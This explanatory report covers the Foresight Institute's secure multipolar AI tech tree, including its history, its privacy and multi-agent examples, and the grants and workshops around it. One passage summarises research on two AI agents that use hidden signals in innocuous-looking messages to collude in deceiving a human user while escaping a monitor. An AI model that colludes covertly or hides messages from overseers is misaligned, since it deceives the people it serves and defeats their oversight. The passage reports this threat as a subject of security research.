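# The Foresight Institute's Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI

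## What the tech tree is and where it came from

The Secure AI Tech Tree is an interactive online map of technologies that people and AI systems may need to cooperate safely, both with each other and among themselves. The Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, launched it in June 2025. The map starts from five goals, such as letting AI systems work together without exposing private data. It links each goal to the technologies it requires, the open problems holding them back and possible solutions, and it lists labs, companies and projects working on them. In its launch newsletter, Foresight Institute (2025) named researchers, funders and policymakers as the intended users. Newcomers can use the map to find a way into the field, funders to see who already works on a given technology, and researchers to look up the problems that block progress.

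Foresight also calls the map the Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree. In a multipolar future, many actors hold advanced AI and none of them dominates. In a unipolar future, a single company, government or AI system dominates. People who expect a unipolar future tend to worry mostly about who controls the dominant system and whether it shares human values. Much of the tree concerns the further problems of a multipolar future, where AI systems with different owners have to strike deals, share data and check each other's claims, perhaps with no higher authority to settle disputes.

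Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson in 1986, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. The institute runs grants, workshops, prizes and fellowships in fields that it thinks established funders neglect, including molecular machines, longevity, neurotechnology, space and computing. According to Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022), its core team grew from three employees to eight that year.

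### The argument in *Gaming the Future*

The ideas behind the tree come from *Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president; Mark S. Miller, chief scientist at the smart-contract company Agoric; and Foresight co-founder Peterson. They argue that cryptography and computer security can let people, and later AIs, cooperate without having to trust one another or a central authority. They developed the book in public, setting up a monthly seminar group to hear talks based on the draft chapters, according to Foresight Institute's *Intelligent Cooperation Intro*. Both the group and the first version of the tree were called Intelligent Cooperation.

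The argument starts from the observation that people want different futures, and some future AIs may want things humans find alien, so no single plan can suit everyone. Duettmann (2024), in an updated *Gaming the Future*, proposes voluntary interaction as a way to deal with this. People mostly agree to deals they expect to benefit from. If a deal makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, economists call it a Pareto improvement, and a long run of such deals should move a civilisation in a direction most of its members like. Duettmann offers this as a rule of thumb, and it should remain one, because two parties can freely agree to something that harms a third.

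Cooperation also needs some means of enforcement. Two strangers may both stand to gain from a deal and still not make it, because neither can be sure that the other will keep to it. Usually a court or a trusted intermediary solves the problem, but courts are slow and stop at borders, and an intermediary can cheat. Cryptography offers partial substitutes:

- A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that can hold the parties' assets and release them once the agreed conditions hold, so that neither side can quietly back out.
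- A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.
- Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data.

All three work the same way whether the party is a person or a program, so the book's authors think tools built for human commerce could later serve AIs.

None of this helps much on a machine that an attacker can take over. Miller made this point at a Foresight workshop in October 2022, and *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* (Duettmann and King, 2022) summarises the event. He argued that the infrastructure people use to cooperate has very bad security, that the damage is limited mainly by the human effort an attack takes, and that AI was already reducing that effort. The book proposes building systems that are secure from the foundations up, instead of adding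 security at the end. It treats cryptocurrency as a useful testing ground, because thieves there have a strong incentive to find every flaw and insecure software fails quickly.

The book also expresses distrust of safety plans that give one government or agency the power to police everyone else, and it favors arrangements in which many parties monitor and check each other. Foresight Institute's 2022 progress report went further, calling law an "outdated tool" for many goals that cryptography could serve better, since code is easy to copy and works across jurisdictions.

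That claim is too strong, because a smart contract can enforce only what a computer can check. If payment depends on whether a shipment arrived undamaged, someone still has to inspect it and report honestly. Cryptography also can't restrain an actor strong enough to take what it wants by force, and the case for a multipolar future depends heavily on whether such an actor appears. Duettmann concedes that the story could end in a winner-takes-all arms race. People within Foresight's own circle also disagreed somewhat about how much decentralisation is worthwhile. Kate Sills, an independent developer who spoke at the 2022 workshop, argued that a centralised time-stamping service is fine as long as it has competitors. She said that cryptographic tools are cheap but decentralised blockchains are expensive.

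### A form borrowed from a game

Foresight created the tech tree to show students and funders which technology to work on next, which a book about why a family of technologies matters may not do. Duettmann set out the method in a 2022 article for Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site. She took the form from *Civilization*, the strategy game in which a player must research one technology to unlock the next. The method is to start from a field's long-term goals, work back to today's capabilities, interview experts about each node (an entry on the map), and then open the map to the public for correction and funding.

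The important step is working backwards from the goal. One example path that Foresight Institute suggested to readers of its early maps concerned asteroid mining. Planning a mine requires knowing what the asteroid contains, so the path included finding out what asteroids are made of. That project is far more tractable than a mine, and someone could fund it now. A survey that started from present research might never have connected it to mining.

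Duettmann also had a practical reason for drawing a picture. In a talk summarised in Foresight Institute's *Desci Boston*, she said that reports can hold the same information but are tedious to read. She described the tree as "a graphical wikipedia" that shows how ideas relate to each other, but said it is hard to decide how much detail to include.

The borrowed form creates a problem because a link on a research map is a forecast, and experts may disagree about it. In the game, the designer decides which technology leads to which, and the links always hold. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* recounts the story that Sid Meier, the game's creator, put the original tree together after only cursory research, meaning to replace it, and kept it because it was fun. Critics have complained ever since that it teaches a problematic model of history. The interviews and the public correction were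 supposed to deal with the uncertainty in the research map's links, so it matters how much of either took place.

### The 2022 tree

The first drafts came out of Foresight's annual conference, Vision Weekend, and so reflected what a self-selected group of guests thought important. Duettmann opened the 2021 European edition with a talk called "Maps & Tech Trees", and Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2021* lists separate sessions on a "Computing & AI Tree" and a "Cryptocommerce & Web 3 Tree". The US edition that year had its own computing and AI session. The Intelligent Cooperation group's notes from the meeting that began its 2022 programme record that many of the tree's nodes dated from Vision Weekend (Foresight Institute, *Intelligent Cooperation Launch 2022*).

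By May 2022 Foresight had prototypes for five fields, each with a named lead: longevity, neurotechnology, nanotechnology, space and intelligent cooperation. Foresight Institute's *Foresight May Newsletter* linked to a video update on each. Ying Tong Lai of the Electric Coin Company, the firm behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, led the intelligent cooperation tree. In October she walked through the current version at the San Francisco workshop where Miller spoke. She told participants that the field's concepts are hard to navigate, and that a map of AI, distributed computing and cryptography helps people see where the three overlap and who might usefully work together. She added that the tree had helped shape her own view of privacy and security. This is modest evidence that mapping a field can teach the person who does it, but it comes from the tree's lead, so we can infer little about other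 users.

Foresight wanted the trees to become places where people could contribute and spend money, but it built much less than it planned. It did offer bounties. Foresight Institute's *Bounty time* explains that domain experts posted challenges for their nodes, and researchers could earn a reward for answers or project proposals on Gitcoin, a platform for cryptocurrency-funded work. In June 2022 Foresight announced winners across the five fields, including intelligent cooperation. Each received 0.15 ETH, according to Foresight Institute's *Molecular Machines Workshop, Forbes Article on Foresight's Work* (2022). That was worth at most about $300 at that month's prices. The rewards were for project ideas, and carrying one out would have required further collaboration with Foresight, which it promised only to explore.

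Crowdsourcing and crowdfunding are harder to trace. In October 2022 Foresight reported that it was still developing comment functions and working on ways for funders to hold a stake in a node, for example through tokens that represent a share of a project's intellectual property. In a talk at the ETHDenver conference, published as Foresight Institute Radio's *DAOs & Tech trees to Fund Nano, Bio, Neurotech*, Duettmann and two colleagues described a possible DAO (an organisation whose members make decisions through software on a blockchain) that would fund the trees and Foresight's fellows. There is no clear public record that the comment functions, the tokens or the DAO went live. Duettmann had noted in Boston that a bounty system based on cryptocurrency would have a narrow user base.

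The public could read the 2022 tree and compete for small prizes attached to it, but it was not the openly edited, self-funding map that the method called for.

### The relaunch in 2025

The project then continued with little public activity for a while. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, particularly AI, published details of a $290,000 grant to Foresight. According to Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023), the grant was meant to support two programmes, the tech trees and Existential Hope, which promotes positive visions of the future. In May 2024 Matjaž Leonardis, a former Foresight fellow, was presenting the trees at an AI trade show in Washington, as Foresight Institute's *Foresight's May Newsletter* (2024) reported.

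Different people built the new version, which came out in June 2025. Linda Petrini, an AI researcher and writer, was its lead curator and strategist. Foresight thanked the Future of Life Institute for the funding. The 2023 grant is the likely source, at least in part, but the published summary does not divide the $290,000 between the two programmes, so the tree's share is unclear. Martin Karlsson provided the software platform, Coordination Network, which is described on coordination.network as a small community that applies language models and shared data structures to complex problems. Karlsson is also listed as a participant in the October 2022 workshop where Lai presented the earlier tree.

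Petrini introduced the tree at an online seminar of the same Intelligent Cooperation group that began by discussing drafts of the book. Foresight Institute's announcement, *Secure AI Tech Tree Launch*, promised an account of the methodology and of the "community input that shaped the final product". This describes a map curated by one person, who consults others and decides what goes in. That is a sensible way to make a map coherent, but it also makes the 2025 tree depend more on one curator's judgement than Duettmann had planned. The most visible new feature is a chatbot, which users can ask for papers, labs or projects relevant to a node.

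### From smart contracts to AI agents

The tree's subject changed along with its builders. Foresight never quite settled what the 2022 tree was about. In its progress report that October, it called the tree the "Secure Computing Tree", but on the page for the five maps it listed the field simply as cryptography. The example paths on that page show an emphasis on blockchain applications. One was about improving private smart contracts, which keep the details of a transaction hidden from the public ledger. Another was about building sustainable communities with utility NFTs, unique digital tokens that give the holder a practical benefit such as access or membership.

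All five of the 2025 tree's goals are about AI. Its builders want AI systems that cooperate, can work together without exposing private data, withstand attack, allow outsiders to inspect and verify them, and act as the people they serve intend. AI had been part of the project from the start. It appeared in the book and in Lai's map, and the ETHDenver talk listed private machine learning among the challenges that the trees were to cover. But the role of cryptography has changed since 2022, when better cryptographic products could be a goal in their own right. In the 2025 tree, cryptography is mainly a means of making AI safer to cooperate with.

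Foresight's other work was moving in the same direction. Foresight Institute's *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (2023) opens with the rapid progress of AI and the question of which areas remain under-explored, and it includes a part on safe multipolar AI scenarios. By 2024, a workshop had "Multipolar Scenarios" in its title. Foresight now lists the tree under a focus area called "Secure AI" (Foresight Institute's *Secure AI*). Foresight had aimed the 2022 maps at new talent and funders, and in 2025 it added policymakers to the intended audience.

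Foresight's newsletter announced a "new" tech tree, while its acknowledgements at the launch thanked the Future of Life Institute for funding "this final iteration". Both descriptions are defensible, since the goals, curator and platform were new but the project went back to 2021. "Final" is the more doubtful word, because coordination.network's *Projects* lists the Secure Multipolar AI Tech Tree as the second of three Foresight entries and gives the third the status "active". Anything written about Foresight's tech trees before June 2025, including every report of a bounty, concerns the earlier maps.

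## How to read the tree and follow a branch

The 2025 tree has four levels: goals, capabilities, challenges and solutions. Coordination Network's *Foresight Tech Trees* lists five goals: an ecosystem in which AI systems cooperate, collaboration between them that keeps data private, AI that is robust and secure against attack, AI transparent enough for outsiders to verify, and agents aligned with the people they serve.

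Each goal branches into capabilities, which appear as black nodes. The privacy goal, for instance, includes secure multi-party computation and federated learning protocols. Orange nodes are challenges, and green nodes are possible solutions.

The links mean different things at different levels. A goal requires its capabilities, and a challenge blocks the capability it branches from, but a link to a green node means only that the approach might help, so a branch with many green nodes may still have no working solution. It also helps to read across branches. Andrew Trask of the privacy nonprofit OpenMined observes in the summary of his talk, Foresight Institute's *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, that nearly all the solutions combine ideas from several branches.

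### Ways in for different readers

Foresight suggests that newcomers start with the whole tree and look for a node they could contribute to. Someone interested in a single goal can ask the chatbot to walk them through that branch node by node. Funders who find an unfamiliar group on the map, such as OpenMined in Foresight's example, can ask about its projects. Specialists can go straight to the orange nodes. The tree includes a short video demonstration, and Petrini's longer launch seminar was recorded as Foresight Institute's *AI Tech Tree Launch*.

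The chatbot's answers are worth checking. After the launch, a reader asked online what would stop advanced AIs from operating outside a system like this, and someone put the question to the chatbot. It replied that nothing could reliably stop them without ubiquitous surveillance or global control over computing power, models and researchers. Another reader objected that control over any one of the three would be enough. That looks right at least for computing power, since nobody can train a large model without it, but the answer was so fluent that a newcomer could easily have missed the mistake.

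The lists of organisations need checking too, because labs and projects have had time to change since the launch.

### Adding up cases without sharing them

The privacy branch is a good one to follow in detail because a few small numbers can show what its main capabilities do. The examples below are standard ones and do not come from the tree.

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of a rare disease they have in total, but none wants to reveal its own count. Hospital A has 12 cases, B has 7 and C has 20. They can use secret sharing, one of the basic methods of secure multi-party computation. They agree to work modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 113 becomes 12.

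Each hospital splits its count into three numbers, called shares, that add up to the count modulo 101. It picks two shares at random and calculates the third so that the sum is correct. It then keeps one share and sends one to each of the other hospitals.

| | Count | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hospital A | 12 | 45 | 30 | 38 |
| From hospital B | 7 | 60 | 22 | 26 |
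| From hospital C | 20 | 10 | 90 | 21 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 39 | 14 | 41 | 85 |

Each hospital adds the shares it holds, modulo 101, and publishes the result. A's shares add up to 115, so it publishes 14. B publishes 41 and C publishes 85. These three numbers add up to 140, which is 39 modulo 101, the correct total.

If A and B compared their shares from hospital C, 10 and 90, before anyone published a sum, they would learn nothing about C's count. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each possibility implies a different count. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, since a true total of 105 would come out as 4. Real systems use much larger numbers.

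Publishing the total can reveal a hospital's count, no matter how good the secret sharing is. A and B can add their own counts, 12 and 7, and subtract the result from the total of 39 to learn that C had 20 cases. They could do the same if the hospitals hired an honest accountant who announced only the total. Larger groups are safer, since with a hundred hospitals, 99 would have to collude to work out the last one's exact count. The method also can't tell whether a hospital reported its count honestly.

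Engineers therefore distinguish input privacy from output privacy. Input privacy means that nobody else sees what each party contributes during the computation. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit explains in *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) that output privacy means an attacker can't learn about the underlying data from the finished result. Secret sharing provides only input privacy.

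### Training a model together

The hospitals might next want a model that predicts which patients will develop the disease. Federated learning lets them train one without moving any patient records. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it briefly on its own patients' records and sends back an update, a list of changes to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions). The server averages the updates and sends out the improved model, and the process repeats.

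The records stay where they are, but the updates depend on them. Take a simple model that multiplies a patient's age and blood pressure by one weight each and adds a constant. Suppose a hospital computes an update from one patient, aged 70 with a blood pressure of 150, and the model's prediction is off by 0.2. Under the usual training method, the change to each weight is proportional to the error times the patient's value, which is 14 for age and 30 for blood pressure. The change to the constant is proportional to the error alone, which is 0.2. Anyone who sees the update can divide 14 and 30 by 0.2 to recover the patient's exact age and blood pressure.

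Real updates usually combine data from many patients and several training steps, which makes it harder to reconstruct private data from them, but researchers have done so in a wide variety of settings. Wilson's *Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* shows that an ordinary participant, not just whoever runs the server, can do this while following the protocol correctly.

One defence is to treat the updates like the case counts. Joseph Near and David Darais describe this method in *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Participants split their updates into shares, so that the server learns only the combined update and can't study any one hospital's. This requires participants to send each other a lot more data, although researchers have found more efficient versions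 and Google has deployed some. But if hospitals A and B collude, they can subtract their own updates from the combined one and recover C's, as they did with the counts.

Near and Darais also describe two alternatives, both of which require the hospitals to trust someone else:

- With homomorphic encryption, the server adds up encrypted updates that it can't read. In the simplest version, a separate party holds the key and must refuse to decrypt individual updates. The participants can avoid relying on this party by splitting the key among themselves.
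- With a secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, the server computes on data that its owner can't see. This can be faster, but the hospitals must trust the processor's manufacturer.

A funder who sees either method on a map like this one should find out whom the users would have to trust and whether they would trust them.

### What differential privacy protects

None of these methods limits what people can learn from the finished model. Near and Darais point out in NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* that trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text from their training data. The strongest known protection is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data can affect the result much.

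The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. A randomised method M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (the Greek letter epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, so if an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular patient is in the data, seeing the result can raise that to at most about 62 percent.

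One patient changes the hospitals' case count by at most 1, so a standard way to meet the definition is to add noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the published total falls within 5 of the true 39 about 92 percent of the time. The total is still useful, and no patient's presence makes much difference to it.

Hospital C's total is much less safe, because A and B can still subtract 19 from the published figure and usually land within 5 of C's true count. To hide the whole hospital, the definition has to treat a hospital, instead of a patient, as the unit that someone might add or remove. If a hospital could have up to 30 cases, the noise would need a scale of 60 at the same ε, and the average error would be 60, larger than the total the hospitals were trying to measure.

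Someone also has to add the noise. Near and Darais describe a method in which each participant adds a little to its own update, so that the combined update contains enough. The method depends on every participant adding its share. Colluding hospitals can also subtract their own noise, which leaves only C's. Full protection against collusion requires each hospital to add more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

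Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive results add up, so ten results at ε = 0.5 give a combined ε of 5, which corresponds to a factor of about 148. More refined accounting gives tighter bounds, but each round of training still reduces privacy somewhat.

How much differential privacy reduces accuracy depends on the model. Near and Darais report that simple models such as decision trees often remain highly accurate, while large neural networks need more noise and can become much less accurate. One remedy is to train a language model on public data first and apply differential privacy only when adapting it to private data. Researchers have nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training this way, though the public data isn't protected.

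"Uses differential privacy" is therefore a weak claim on its own. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) to help organisations assess such promises. For a project on the privacy branch, a funder would want to know the value of ε, whether the guarantee protects a single patient or a whole hospital, and how many results it covers. Even a strong guarantee allows an analysis to show that smokers get a disease more often, and anyone who knows that a person smokes can then infer that this person is at higher risk.

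### When learning agents fail to cooperate

Foresight's example for specialists is an orange node about multi-agent learning, in which several AI systems learn at once, each adapting to the others. According to the node, this "can devolve into selfish or oscillatory behavior instead of converging to stable cooperation". Two simple games show how this happens.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what happens when agents act selfishly. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent always scores more by defecting. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two agents that reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

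Agents that learn by trial and error can also end up defecting against each other. If the other agent cooperates with probability p regardless of past moves, defecting earns 1 + 4p on average and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting is better by 1 + p for any p. An agent that repeats whatever has earned the most will learn to defect, and so will its partner.

Repeated play gives agents a reason to cooperate if they remember what happened. Suppose each round has a probability d of being followed by another, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Continued cooperation earns 3/(1 − d) points on average. Defecting now earns 5 points once and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation does at least as well when d is 0.5 or more. When d is 0.5, both earn 6 points, and when d is 0.8, cooperation earns 15 and defection earns 9.

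This shows that cooperation can last, but learning agents may never find it. Two agents that always defect are also stable, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The threat is also fragile, because an agent that mistakes a delayed message for a betrayal will end the cooperation permanently. Around 2018, several researchers tried learning methods that take account of the other player's policy, the rule it uses to choose its moves. These agents cooperated more often than ordinary learners in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but the methods assumed that each agent could see the other's internal parameters. Competing companies would probably not allow that. Proving facts about an agent without exposing its code might help, but that work fits better under the goal of transparent and verifiable AI.

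Matching pennies shows the oscillation. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match, and the second wins a point from the first if they differ. If both start with heads, the second player wants to switch to tails. The first then wants to switch to tails too, so the second wants to go back to heads, and the switching never ends. The only stable arrangement is for both to choose at random, with equal chances of heads and tails.

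Learning in small steps doesn't necessarily bring the players to the 50–50 point. Suppose both adjust their probability of choosing heads at the same time, each in the direction that would have raised their own payoff, with a step size of 0.1. Their probabilities circle the 50–50 point and move about 8 percent further from it with every step, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. Agents that adapt quickly can therefore keep each other from settling on a strategy, while one that stops adapting becomes easy to exploit.

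In matching pennies, one player's win is the other's loss, so the players can't gain by cooperating. But oscillation can also hurt agents that want the same thing. Two delivery robots trying to pass each other in a corridor can block each other indefinitely if they keep moving to the same side at the same time. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a field that includes both coordination between agents with the same goals and cooperation between agents that could gain by working together but might also come into conflict.

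### Agents that talk to each other

Unlike the learners in these games, the AI agents that companies now deploy are already trained and often deal with each other in ordinary language. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that earlier research on multi-agent learning gives only a partial view of how such systems behave. A specialist who starts from the orange node should therefore ask whether a proposed solution works for agents that negotiate in ordinary language, or only for agents that train against each other in a fixed game.

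Stable cooperation between agents can also be a problem. Schroeder de Witt describes two agents that post apparently harmless messages on a shared board while using hidden signals to work together to deceive a human user. An overseer who reads every message sees nothing wrong. Checking each agent separately might not reveal the danger either, because some attacks look innocent until someone looks at the agents' actions together.

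The privacy tools offer limited help here so far. Schroeder de Witt notes that federated learning assumes largely cooperative participants and doesn't secure open-ended interactions between agents that may act strategically. Cryptographers have studied secure multi-party computation for decades, but nobody yet knows how much performance agents would lose in exchange for privacy when they interact freely in natural language. As of 2025, smart contracts and zero-knowledge proofs did not scale to the most advanced models.

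The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme aimed at this gap. The *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* describes ARIA's plans to fund open-source tools and basic research into new ways for agents to coordinate securely. ARIA also plans an "Arena", a series of open challenges with multi-million-pound prize funds, in which teams would test the tools and research.

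## Using the tree to choose grants and run workshops

A funder can look for gaps by picking a challenge in the tree and asking the groups listed there what they are doing and what they lack. Important work that nobody is doing becomes a candidate for a grant. The Foresight Institute's launch post, *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI*, says the lists of groups will make gaps easier to spot, but it leaves the choice of grants to the funder.

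An empty space on the map doesn't prove there is a gap worth filling. The curator may have missed a group, a company may be working on the problem privately, or specialists may have good reasons to leave it alone. A long list of groups can also mislead, since they may all neglect the same part of a problem.

A better test is whether the work would happen without the grant. More efficient ways to combine model updates securely are a weak candidate, because Google has already deployed some and has its own reasons to improve them. A study of how much performance AI agents lose when they negotiate privately looks stronger. Schroeder de Witt found that nobody knew the answer, and because the answer would be useful to many developers, no single company has much reason to pay for the study.

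Foresight once planned to connect its trees directly to funding. Foresight Institute's *DAOs & Tech trees to Fund Nano, Bio, Neurotech* describes a plan in which entrepreneurs would bid to work on challenges posted to the nodes, and domain experts and funders would choose among the proposals. The 2022 bounties were a small trial of part of this plan, but the much larger grant programme that followed works differently.

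### The grant programme since 2023

Foresight introduced its AI safety grants at a workshop in July 2023, before their official launch. It listed three areas: neurotechnology, cryptography and security for AI, and safe multipolar scenarios. By November 2024 it had added a fourth, automated research and forecasting, and was offering $1.5–2 million a year. In January 2025, Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) raised the total to $4.5–5.5 million. Earlier grants had ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000.

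The programme didn't stay at that level for long. Later in 2025, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* carried a notice that the focus was shifting and that Foresight would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round. Foresight then announced two "AI nodes" in Berlin and the San Francisco Bay Area, which are physical hubs unrelated to the nodes of the tree. Grantees can work there and apply for computing power as well as money.

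Foresight Institute's *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* lists the seven funding areas the hubs opened with. Three are close to the tree's subject: AI for security, private AI, and decentralised and cooperative AI. The others cover scientific tools and forecasting, neurotechnology, longevity and nanotechnology. An earlier 2026 version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* put total funding at about $3 million a year, with typical grants of $10,000–100,000. The budget had therefore fallen by roughly a third or more, while the programme covered more fields.

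Foresight changed the areas again for the round that closed on 31 October 2026. The current version of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* has three calls:

- **Local compute:** computing power that individuals or communities own and control.
- **Coordination and accountability:** better ways for people and AI systems to work together, AI insurance and open governance.
- **AI-first science:** nanotechnology, brain emulation and some areas of biology.

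Typical grants are now $30,000 to $100,000, and the page no longer gives an annual total. It also no longer names computer security as an area, so someone who finds a promising security problem on the tree may need another funder. Foresight expects reviews to take about three months, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027.

### How Foresight picks projects

Foresight's staff first check whether proposals fit the call and are good enough, then send the strong ones to technical advisers. In January 2025, Foresight promised at least three advisers and a 15-minute interview for every proposal that passed the first check. By May, Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) no longer specified the number of advisers, and the interview had become optional. Most unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback, so they can't easily learn whether an adviser thought the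 problem was unimportant or the team was too weak.

The criteria have been fairly stable. Foresight looks for projects that could reduce existential risk from AI, can show concrete results within one to three years, and have a capable team. It encourages speculative projects with a large potential benefit. In 2026 it added a strong preference for people who will work in person at one of the hubs and for projects that use AI to do much of the work. It also went from preferring open-source results to requiring them.

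Some of these rules could work against filling gaps in the tree. Suppose the only team able to solve an important problem on the tree is in Toronto and doesn't want to travel. A funder guided by the tree alone would support that team, but Foresight might prefer a less important project in Berlin. There is a case for Foresight's approach, because researchers who share an office can help each other in ways that funding alone can't. But applicants need to know about this preference, which the tree doesn't show.

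None of these grant documents mentions the tree. The January request came out five months before the 2025 tree, so it could hardly have cited the finished version, but the later pages could have. Even Foresight Institute's *New tech tree for secure AI, Nobel laureate David Baker interview*, the newsletter that announced the tree, advertised the next grant deadline as a separate item. Reviewers may consult the tree privately, but applicants don't have to name a node or show who else is working on their problem.

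### Matching the grants to the five goals

The grants and the tree cover overlapping subjects. The table compares specific lines of the January 2025 request with the tree's goals. Foresight hasn't published such a comparison, so the matches are this report's own, and some lines could reasonably be matched to other goals.

| Line in the 2025 request | Closest goal in the tree |
|---|---|
| Computer security techniques and hardened hardware | Secure and robust AI |
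| Automated attacks to find weaknesses | Secure and robust AI |
| Cryptography for trustworthy coordination | Cooperative AI ecosystem, and partly privacy and verification |
| Game theory for interactions between people and AIs | Cooperative AI ecosystem |
| Avoiding collusion and deception | Cooperative AI ecosystem, and partly verification |
| Principal-agent problems and active inference agents | Aligned AI agents |
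| AI-enabled research for safe AI development | None |
| Forecasting methods | None |
| Brain-computer interfaces | None |
| Whole brain emulation | None |
| Simplified brain emulation | None |

A principal-agent problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests or knows more. Active inference is a theory, originally from neuroscience, in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true.

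Five of the eleven lines have no branch, and all five concern neurotechnology or automated research. Whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer) is the most debatable case. Foresight hopes that software based on human brains would share human values, so whole brain emulation could go under aligned agents. But that goal covers agents that do what the people they serve intend, and a copied person might not do that.

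Some parts of the tree have no matching grant. Foresight's 2025 rules excluded general alignment research, which covers much of the work the fifth goal seems to call for. Privacy was not listed separately in January, although the May guidelines added privacy-preserving computing infrastructure to the security area.

The areas announced for the hubs fit the tree better. Security, private AI and cooperative AI correspond closely to three of its goals, and Foresight chose them within months of the tree's launch. The tree may have influenced that choice, but the areas would probably resemble it even if nobody had consulted it, because Foresight produced both and *Gaming the Future* had already brought these themes together.

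OpenMined, which appears on the tree, is also a Foresight grantee, and so is Schroeder de Witt. Another grantee is Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI, whose project, described in Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), would fit the security branch well. Gleave's team planned to measure how the computing power needed to exploit an AI system varies with the system's size and how much training against attacks it has had. If attacks still need little computing power as models grow, developers will need better defences than more of the same training. A map that listed this work could help funders learn about it before paying for something similar.

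### A workshop that used a tree

The clearest documented case of a Foresight tree guiding a discussion comes from another field. In May 2022, researchers, entrepreneurs and funders met in San Francisco for a two-day workshop on ageing. Duettmann and King (2022), in *2022 Longevity Workshop*, describe how it worked:

1. An overview of the field, based on Foresight's longevity tree, opened the event.
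2. Speakers presented unsolved problems, and the organisers placed them on the tree.
3. Participants voted for the most important problems.
4. Working groups formed around these and proposed ways to make progress.
5. Participants voted on the proposals, and the winners received $500 awards.

The winners could develop their ideas further and enter them for the Longevity Prize, which offered up to $20,000.

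Nine groups presented projects. One winning group chose the extracellular matrix, the mesh of proteins and other molecules that surrounds cells and becomes stiff and fragile with age. Its members argued that researchers had badly neglected this area and lacked the tools to measure the damage or repair it. They proposed a $10,000 workshop, a $10,000 research project and a new grant category. They also wanted to improve the longevity tree's extracellular matrix node so that others could find what they had learned, but it's unclear whether they made the changes.

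The tree helped participants organise problems, but it may not have helped them find new ones. The speakers chose their topics before anyone placed those topics on the map, and many had a stake in the conclusions. The cryonics group, for example, included the heads of two cryonics companies and concluded that cryonics was the most undervalued area in longevity. The group may be right, but its vote is weak evidence because its members were already enthusiastic about cryonics.

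To adapt the method to the 2025 tree, an organiser could pick one branch before the event, contact the groups listed under each challenge, and ask which problems nobody is working on. Speakers could then address those problems or explain why the tree is wrong. It would also help to have a few judges who won't benefit from the result, and to make one person responsible for sending corrections to the curator afterwards.

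### Four workshops on security and AI

Foresight's own security and AI workshops have followed a similar pattern of short talks, working groups and project proposals, but have used the tree much less.

| Workshop | Participants | Projects | Votes and prizes | Recorded role of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, San Francisco | About 65 | 7 | None reported | A talk |
| July 2023, San Francisco | About 60 | 7 | Attendees voted; 3 winners | None |
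| May 2024, San Francisco | About 60 | 7 | None reported | A talk on the programme |
| July 2026, Berlin | About 80 | Not listed | $10,000, by attendee vote | None |

Lai presented the tree in 2022, but none of the seven project summaries refers to it. Duettmann and King record that the groups answered questions about what they wanted to do, what was new about it, and how to check whether it had worked. The list could easily have included a question about where the project belonged on the tree, though some projects would have been hard to place. One group wanted to simulate people who were dead or too busy to talk, and another wanted to use prediction markets to judge which scientific research had mattered most.

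At least one of the 2022 ideas was carried out. A group proposed an annual $10,000 prize, named after the computer security pioneer Norm Hardy, for systems in which the secure way to do something is also the easy way. Foresight Institute later launched the prize with sponsorship from Agoric and Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised computing, and has continued to award it. The group included Duettmann and two people from Agoric, so it had better access to an organiser and a sponsor than most workshop groups do.

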